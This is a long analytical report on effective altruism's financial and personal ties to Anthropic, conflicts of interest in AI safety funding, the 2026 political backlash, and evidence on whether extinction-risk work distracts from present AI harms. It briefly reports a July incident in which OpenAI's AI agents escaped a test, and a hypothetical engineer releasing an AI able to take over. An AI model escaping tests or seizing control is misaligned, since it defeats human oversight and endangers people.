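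The figures are striking, but they don't establish the motive Jacobin infers from them, since charities often fund researchers in their own field, as cancer charities do. The same funder has also promised $1 billion to health and poverty programmes in 2026, which will change the balance. Jacobin has stronger support for its claim that much safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, training models on human feedback made chatbots easier to control and also much easier to sell.

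These problems become more serious as the community grows. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, looks back on nearly 20 years as a friendly outsider, during which the community grew from a blog into a set of powerful institutions. Sharing friends, donors and assumptions does little harm to others when a circle of bloggers does it, but much more when the institutions involved advise governments.

### Friendships and fortunes

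Williams (2026) published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Williams argues that the effective altruism movement is too entangled with AI companies to oppose them and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wants humanists to take the lead instead.

Some of the ties are personal. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its head, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as Dario Amodei of OpenAI and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky then joined OpenAI's board. The Amodeis later left to help found Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works too. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving the funder after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. Scribner notes that neither Amodei has identified as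 an effective altruist, so Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, goes too far in calling the company "basically an EA organization".

The money is a bigger concern than the friendships. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and Forbes estimated early in 2026 that each held just over 1.8 per cent of the company. Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion, which would make those pledges worth about $150 billion, around 180 times what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. The pledges do not appear to be legally binding. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of the staff also take part in donation matching, which added three dollars to every dollar that early employees gave. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz,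 2026) objects that many of the newly rich employees are effective altruists or sympathisers.

The company also plans to give. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion, to a new fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make direct payments to particular groups, possibly including workers harmed by AI's effects on jobs.

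Anthropic will own the fund outright, for flexibility. This also exempts the fund from the rules for American charitable foundations, which must publish their grants and usually pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year. Anthropic promises that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. Crary (2026), in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, warns that philanthropy can launder a company's reputation, as when gas companies advertise their work with conservationists. A family that received a payment from the fund would still benefit, whatever the motive.

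Anthropic's founders can give away their shares without losing control of the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share held through the founders' own company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders keep that vote however much equity they donate, until the number of them in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. The seven founders could therefore control a leading AI company and also be the main funders of the groups that monitor it.

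A group that hopes for this money has a reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise. If the price fell by a third, the founders' planned giving would shrink by $50 billion. A charity that campaigned successfully for a ban on superintelligence could lose much of its future income. Even if nobody threatens the charity, its staff may avoid subjects that annoy donors, and donors may prefer applicants who agree with them. There is some evidence of this kind of influence in medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

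Charities are already preparing to expand in the hope of donations, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Existing grants raise the same worry. Moskovitz has donated his early stake in Anthropic, so he no longer has a personal interest in it, but whichever charity holds the shares does. In a post on X, Bass (2026) alleged that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio, and that the evaluator METR therefore cannot judge Anthropic's models independently. The figures are unverified, and the post gives no example of METR softening a finding.

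METR's recent work suggests the opposite. In November 2026 it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's AI progress was accelerating. Other safety advocates attacked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, calling it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

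Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than the main bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accuses Anthropic of watering down earlier bills and of planning a stock market listing that would weaken its governance. Transformer's publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Bass lists as part of the "Anthropic Network". Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes a similar charge.

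So people with financial links to Anthropic's backers have criticised the company harshly, but mostly over the details of a bill or a report. Williams's larger worry is whether the movement can oppose building superintelligence at all. Most of this criticism also came before the founders had shares they could sell on a stock exchange, so it is weak evidence of how grantees will behave once the large donations arrive.

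### Utilitarians at AI companies

Williams's essay appeared in *AI Frontiers*, the Center for AI Safety's magazine. Two months earlier, the magazine had published a harsher essay, *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), by the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks. He argues that utilitarian employees of AI companies could endanger humanity because of their values.

Total utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, whichever species has it. If AIs turn out to be sentient, easy to copy and capable of more pleasure than people, giving them nearly all of the world's resources would maximize that total. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have discussed a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent.

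Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction, but he fears they might risk it. For example, voters might decide to keep humans in control of AI. An engineer who believes this will deprive the universe of an astronomical amount of happiness might then release an AI that can take over, knowing that humans could die out as a result. Hendrycks calls this an insider threat. He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the government could block utilitarians' influence within AI companies.

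In the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, several effective altruists replied that they worry about human extinction more than almost anyone. They also pointed out that a utilitarian who wanted a universe of happy AIs would still have to solve the alignment problem, because an AI with arbitrary goals would not aim at anyone's happiness. This is a good answer to the fear that utilitarians would race ahead carelessly, but it doesn't address the engineer in the example, whose AI does aim at happiness and who wants to overrule the voters.

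One participant objected that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because it leads to an unwelcome conclusion, although impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves. Hendrycks prefers "Eigenism", which weights each person's well-being by how closely connected they are to you. Critics said that, by this logic, people might favour their own sex or race. They added that, in the paper setting out the theory, a family dog has about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

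The essay's weakest part is its evidence about what employees believe. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, not a survey result, and it is not specific to effective altruists. The marriages and shared houses that Hendrycks lists are evidence of social ties, but they do not show what anyone would do in a crisis. Hendrycks has himself advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

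His remedy would be hard to apply without the government examining people's moral beliefs, which should alarm anyone who values freedom of conscience. A company could guard against the same danger by making sure no employee can release a model or change its values alone. That would also stop spies and people with a grudge.

### The campaign of September 2026

The Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic began months before its campaign against effective altruism. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned the company from government contracts on 27 February 2026 because it would not let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. Hegseth has accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

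Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September widened the dispute. Within a week the Pentagon had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, had called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, referred to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini traces the administration's hostility to the fear that regulation would hurt the stock market and let China catch up.

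Allies outside the government joined the criticism. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to make others obey. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei wrote that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. The quotation is genuine, and health economists make similar comparisons when deciding which treatments to fund, but the comparison understandably repels people.

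Each side accuses the other of running a secret campaign. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges that the movement exploited three events to win support for a government slowdown: the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Coxon's resignation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) focuses on Coxon. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) blames the AI industry and the White House for the attacks on safety advocates.

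| Allegation | Evidence offered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists planned the push for a slowdown (Wang) | Two non-profits that supported the letter have staff or funders with ties to the movement | A plan made before the events |
| Coxon's resignation was part of a media operation (Goertzel) | Coxon belonged to an organised community worried about AI before joining the companies | Proof that others directed it |
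| The industry drove the backlash (Johnston) | Many of the busiest accounts have ties to AI investors, their political groups or the White House | Payments or instructions |

Wang's evidence is mostly about careers and donations. Page Hedley, for example, helps lead Guidelight, one of the two non-profits. Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. But Hedley became a director there in 2024, two years after Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed, so the money is weak evidence. The letter also openly named both non-profits. Its 1,300 signatories worked at the leading AI companies. According to Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, they included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

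Safety advocates did coordinate, as environmental groups and gun owners do. They shared funders, organised a letter and advised one another to have draft laws ready for a crisis. Hiding their role or inventing the danger would have been much worse, but OpenAI itself disclosed the July incident. The other non-profit behind the letter, Encode AI, doesn't look like an arm of Anthropic. In October, Amodei responded to one of its lawyers, Nathan Calvin, during the argument over Anthropic's draft bill.

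Johnston's case has similar gaps. He collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, each of which surged right after Coxon resigned. One would expect a surge after a post with 173 million views, even if nobody had organised the attacks. Johnston also chose the accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all critics have ties to the industry. He reports that some of the busiest accounts had no such ties, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype. The argument has meanwhile reached Europe, where MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* raises the same suspicion about the EU's AI Act.

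### Whether the name now does harm

The attacks have not reassured the public. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since they began. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, though most of them probably have no opinion about effective altruism.

The effective altruist name is likely to do more damage in Washington. A Republican who hears that effective altruists support a bill now has a reason to avoid it, whatever it contains, and the movement is easy to accuse of partisanship because its members lean left. Doug Fiefia's victory in Utah suggests that a Republican can still support AI safety laws by presenting them as a defence against the industry's money. Researchers could measure the damage by showing legislators' staff the same bill with different sponsors.

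Many people have already dropped the "effective altruist" label. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill writes that much of the movement adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed. Dropping the label is reasonable for people who no longer hold the beliefs, but it looks like concealment when a group still holds them and still depends on the same donors. Such concealment would make Sankar's description of the movement as an "unseen force" more accurate.

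### Remedies

The simplest remedy is disclosure. Organisations could publish how much of their income comes from people or foundations with large holdings in AI companies, and their staff could declare their own shares. Officials would then know the financial interests of the people advising them. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, however. The 2017 OpenAI grant went ahead even though its public record mentioned both the shared house and the engagement.

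People with a stake in a company, or a relative who runs it, could also recuse themselves from decisions that affect it. Courts and medical journals have such rules. These rules are harder to follow in AI safety funding because, by one recent estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate grants. Many of them have friends, former colleagues or spouses at AI companies, so recusal would work only if funders trained many more evaluators.

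Foundations could sell their AI shares so that a law that hurt AI companies would no longer hurt the groups they fund, but they would give up any later gains, which might be large. Longer grants would also help, because a group with five years of guaranteed funding can publish an unwelcome report more safely than one that must reapply every year.

A cap on each donor's share of a group's budget would go further, but it could hurt groups that rely on one donor. Suppose a group gets $8 million of its $10 million budget from one foundation. If no donor could supply more than a fifth, the group would have to find $6 million elsewhere or shrink to $2.5 million. Groups would therefore need to find new donors before a cap took effect. Governments are the obvious candidates, but an administration that calls AI risk a hoax is unlikely to pay for research into it. Small donations from the public would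 be safer from political pressure, though they would take years to build up.

Donors could also let other people make the decisions. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let a panel of 50 residents, selected to reflect the population, give away €25 million of her inheritance, and they divided it among 77 organisations. A similar panel could sensibly decide how to split a budget between preventing catastrophes, helping displaced workers and bringing AI to poor countries. It should leave the choice of projects to experts, because it would be poorly placed to choose between two proposals in technical safety research. Giving such panels one per cent of the Anthropic founders' pledges, about $1.5 billion, would let them distribute more than Coefficient Giving granted in 2025.

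Where a harm or benefit falls on a particular group, that group could control the grants. Workers who label disturbing material for AI companies know better than a foundation in San Francisco what help they need, and farmers in Malawi could judge which AI tools were worth having. This works less well for the risk of extinction, which threatens everyone, and local elites might take over the committees that award the grants. If the donor could cancel the arrangement after a decision it disliked, the dependence that troubles Saunders-Hastings would largely remain, so the donor would have to give the money irrevocably.

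## Whether work on catastrophic risk takes attention from present harms

AI already causes harm through biased decisions, lost work, exploited labour and misinformation. Some people who study these harms think warnings about human extinction draw attention away from them. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a reply. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee called fears of extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

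Warnings of catastrophe could displace present harms in public concern, news coverage, funding or lawmakers' time. Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring, but a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other, and a legislature can debate only so many bills in a session. Present harms might get little attention for many reasons, so critics have to show that these harms would get more if people talked less about catastrophe.

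### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the stories would differ only in subject.

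Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so the second study asked about likelihood and impact separately. The third study asked all three questions. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

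| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28 (five-point scale) | Not asked | +0.25 (five-point), +0.31 (ten-point) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18 (five-point) | Not asked | +0.12 (five-point), +0.14 (ten-point) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Not asked | +0.36 (ten-point) | +0.07 (ten-point) |
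| Impact of immediate harms | Not asked | −0.42 (ten-point) | +0.11 (ten-point) |

When Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested, three effects remained clear: the two increases on the five-point scale for existential risks and the first study's increase for immediate harms. Reading about extinction made people take it more seriously but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

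The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction. The third study had more participants and found no drop, but its participants were all American, so it cannot rule out an effect among the British half of the second study's sample.

Reading five headlines in one sitting may also affect people differently from years of warnings. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. A voter who thinks both problems are serious may still choose a candidate based on promises about only one of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

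*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by campaigners that made people choose between messages. The campaigners surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

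If extinction is the theme least likely to move people, it is probably not distracting them from worries about jobs and children. But inequality also did badly, which should worry anyone who expects the public to demand a fair division of AI's benefits. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people behind AI regulation, and they recommend talking about jobs and children partly to win support for measures against catastrophe. They tested which messages people preferred, but did not check whether anyone then signed a petition or called a representative. In their focus groups, people who feared for their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw the threat as a political problem.

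### News coverage and online interest

Extinction did not dominate news about AI in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify the harms in English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In American outlets, 37.3 per cent of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31.1 per cent covered deliberate misuse, 20.2 per cent covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0 per cent covered safety failures and limitations. The last category includes unreliable chatbots, so extinction's share was smaller than that, although some of the misuse stories were about weapons.

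Some coverage of discrimination was about groups other than those critics have in mind. Its share was highest in right-leaning American outlets, at 36.1 per cent, where many stories accused AI of bias against conservatives. The share was 24.9 per cent in left-leaning outlets, which wrote about cases such as mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour.

These shares cannot show what newspapers would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction. The sample also ends almost two years before the publicity over Jacob Coxon's resignation.

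Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, examined whether attention to present harms fell after the spring of 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and a public statement on extinction suddenly made existential risk a popular topic. Google searches for algorithmic bias rose afterwards, and searches for most of the best-known critics of the industry held steady or rose. Several of those critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a statistical model, more interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The model showed no clear effect for most topics.

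Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about catastrophe, calls each piece of this evidence weak. The model assumes that no unmeasured influence affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald concedes is probably false. The analysis appeared in December 2023, too early to detect a slow change. Later search data suggest that present harms prompt more interest in regulation than the risk of extinction does. Trippenbach and colleagues found hardly any searches for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

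### Funding

Funding is divided much less evenly than public concern. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 AI safety funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from at least $566 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $1 billion of the 2026 figure, which may include some work on other catastrophic risks. The total also counts some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another.

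One of the largest programmes on the other side is Humanity AI, in which ten American foundations have promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, labour, education, the arts and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the first pooled grants, which include $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and TechEquity. All three study or campaign on harms from the technology industry. In Europe, 18 funders have pledged €10 million, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

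If Humanity AI spends evenly, the safety funders will give about 18 times as much in 2026. That ratio is rough because Humanity AI's members also make separate grants and part of the safety money goes to present harms. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, includes AI's impact on young people.

Even an accurate ratio would not show that one cause took money from the other. More than half of the money for AI safety comes through Coefficient Giving. If its main donors lost interest in the field, their record suggests they would spend more on malaria or pandemics, and perhaps nothing on biased hiring software.

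Foundations that already funded work on present harms offer a better test of the diversion claim. Grunewald found that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, after the surge of interest in extinction risk. The second grant is worth nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute also rose, from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Two organisations are a very small sample, but they fared better than one would expect if the diversion claim were true.

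Funding for work on catastrophic risk could still divert attention from present harms, even if no foundation moves a grant from one to the other. A cause with a much larger budget can pay for more fellowships, reports and meetings with officials, so lawmakers will hear about it more often. This seems the most plausible way for the funding gap to hurt people who suffer from present harms.

### Lawmakers' time

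In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find which of 24 risks appeared in 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills and agency papers. The last column counts the documents that described specific measures against each risk.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all documents | Documents with detailed measures |
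|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Concentrated power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 3% | 1 |

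Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI pursuing its own goals, the classic fear behind warnings of extinction. But it appears in fewer documents than dangerous capabilities, which safety groups also lobby about, so the comparison depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. Security flaws and competition get far more space than any of these. If something has crowded discrimination out of federal policy, those two topics are more likely causes than superintelligence. The unfair distribution of AI's benefits barely comes up.

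The count gives failed bills the same weight as laws, and leaves out general laws, such as civil rights statutes, that forbid many discriminatory decisions whether or not AI makes them. MIT researchers acknowledge that the language model also tends to overstate coverage where there is little. A single total for six years cannot show whether coverage of one subject rose as coverage of another fell.

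Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive US state law on AI, and it mainly addressed discrimination. It required developers of high-risk systems, and the businesses that used them, to take care that the systems did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops that duty and covers only automated systems that help make "consequential decisions" about people. The privacy group EPIC points out that it also drops a requirement for businesses to set up risk management programmes.

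Illinois passed SB 315, which deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobby group Engine, explains that the law follows those of California and New York but adds mandatory outside audits from 2028. OpenAI endorsed the bill, though it had opposed similar ones before.

Protection against catastrophe grew in the year that protection against discrimination shrank, as a critic could reasonably point out. But Colorado's original law was broad and contested from the start, which explains the state's retreat more simply than fear of extinction does. Polis had reservations when he signed it, and legislators had tried to amend it twice in 2025. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that it was "pretty aggressive". It would have applied to employers, banks and landlords across the state. The Illinois law binds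 only the developers of the most advanced models, which gave far fewer businesses a reason to fight it.

The busiest subject in state legislatures in 2026 was a present harm. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Fourteen states enacted laws on these or similar products, and Republicans fully controlled eight of those states. Only three states have laws on catastrophic risks from advanced models. Some other new state laws include duties to prevent discrimination, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). If state lawmakers are spending less time on discrimination, child safety may have taken up more of that time than extinction risk has.

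### Why companies might prefer distant dangers

Surveys and document counts could miss attention being diverted earlier, when a few influential people decide which problems to discuss. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Joe Biden and made voluntary promises about "the most significant sources of AI risks". In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender call the promises toothless and accuse company laboratories of pointing regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The Wire Science suggests that companies do this because warning of a hypothetical threat demands much less sacrifice than dealing with harm they already cause. A company that admits its hiring software is biased, for example, has to fix or withdraw it.

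Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that people also copy one another in deciding what to worry about, so a dramatic subject can take over a whole debate. A debate about extinction may leave out AI's benefits and how to make the change it brings fair to groups already at a disadvantage. It may also leave out the problems of whole continents. In Kenya, for example, misinformation has already caused serious trouble. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

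Britain offers the best examples of an institution choosing between the two concerns. At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international meetings were better places to discuss present harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's work, but ministers justified the change mainly on grounds of crime and national security.

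Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) criticise the diversion argument premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, since the success of ChatGPT can explain both the boom and the fear. Executives already had influence over policy, and those in industries such as tobacco used theirs to play risks down. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation. The paper's conclusion suits Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but these are good points.

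Later events support both sides. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, makes little sense if the whole industry wants lawmakers to think about catastrophe. But OpenAI's support for the Illinois law fits the critics' prediction fairly well. The leading companies were already publishing safety plans, so a law that requires such plans adds little to what they must do, even with an audit. Many companies would probably prefer no regulation, with a narrow law on distant dangers as their second choice.

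### Tools that could serve both concerns

Many people on both sides want the same institutions. An essay in TIME observes that outside audits have already uncovered bias in facial recognition and could later catch AI systems that escape human control. It also suggests a standards body and human oversight of critical decisions. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely, which would give people who fear extinction a reason to work on them. Controls on misuse would also make sense to either side. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) considers other AI risks more urgent than extinction, and expects reckless or malicious people to cause disasters with AI long before AI could cause them alone.

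But a tool designed for one concern may do little for the other. An audit for catastrophic risk might test whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. An audit for discrimination might compare how often a bank's software refuses black and white applicants with similar finances. These audits need different experts and data, and they usually inspect different companies. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some such trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

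Incident reports have the same limitation. The reports that California requires from large developers would not include a tenant whom an algorithm wrongly turned down. A government office that already collects reports of one kind of harm could fairly cheaply collect reports of the other, if legislators told it to. Liability needs less adaptation, because the family of a teenager whom a chatbot harmed and the victims of an AI-assisted attack could both sue for negligence. A company that fears either lawsuit has a reason to test its products more carefully.

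The two sides have also helped each other politically, for example by both opposing the failed attempt to freeze state AI laws. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. Some people who fear extinction from AI now make the opposite complaint, that Republicans who dislike rules about bias have become suspicious of anything called AI safety.

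### Data that would decide each version

Researchers could test all four versions by comparing what happened with a good estimate of what would have happened without the warnings.

| Version | Data to collect | Result that would show diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | A survey that follows the same people for a year, sends some of them regular news about extinction, and asks everyone to divide a fixed budget among AI problems | People who get the news give less to present harms |
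| News coverage | Daily counts of stories about present harms before and after sudden events such as Coxon's resignation | These stories fall by more than other technology news, and stay down |
| Funding | Grants and rejected applications at foundations that begin to fund AI safety | Their grants for work on fairness fall compared with those of similar foundations |
| Lawmakers' time | Hearings, staff assignments and bills in each state, year by year | States that take up catastrophic risk then do less about present harms than similar states |

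Whether funding has shifted should be the easiest to test, because foundations already keep the records, although few publish the applications they reject. Shifts in lawmakers' time are the hardest to study. An aide who drops a bill on biased hiring to work on something else may leave no record of that choice, so researchers would have to interview staff as well as count documents.
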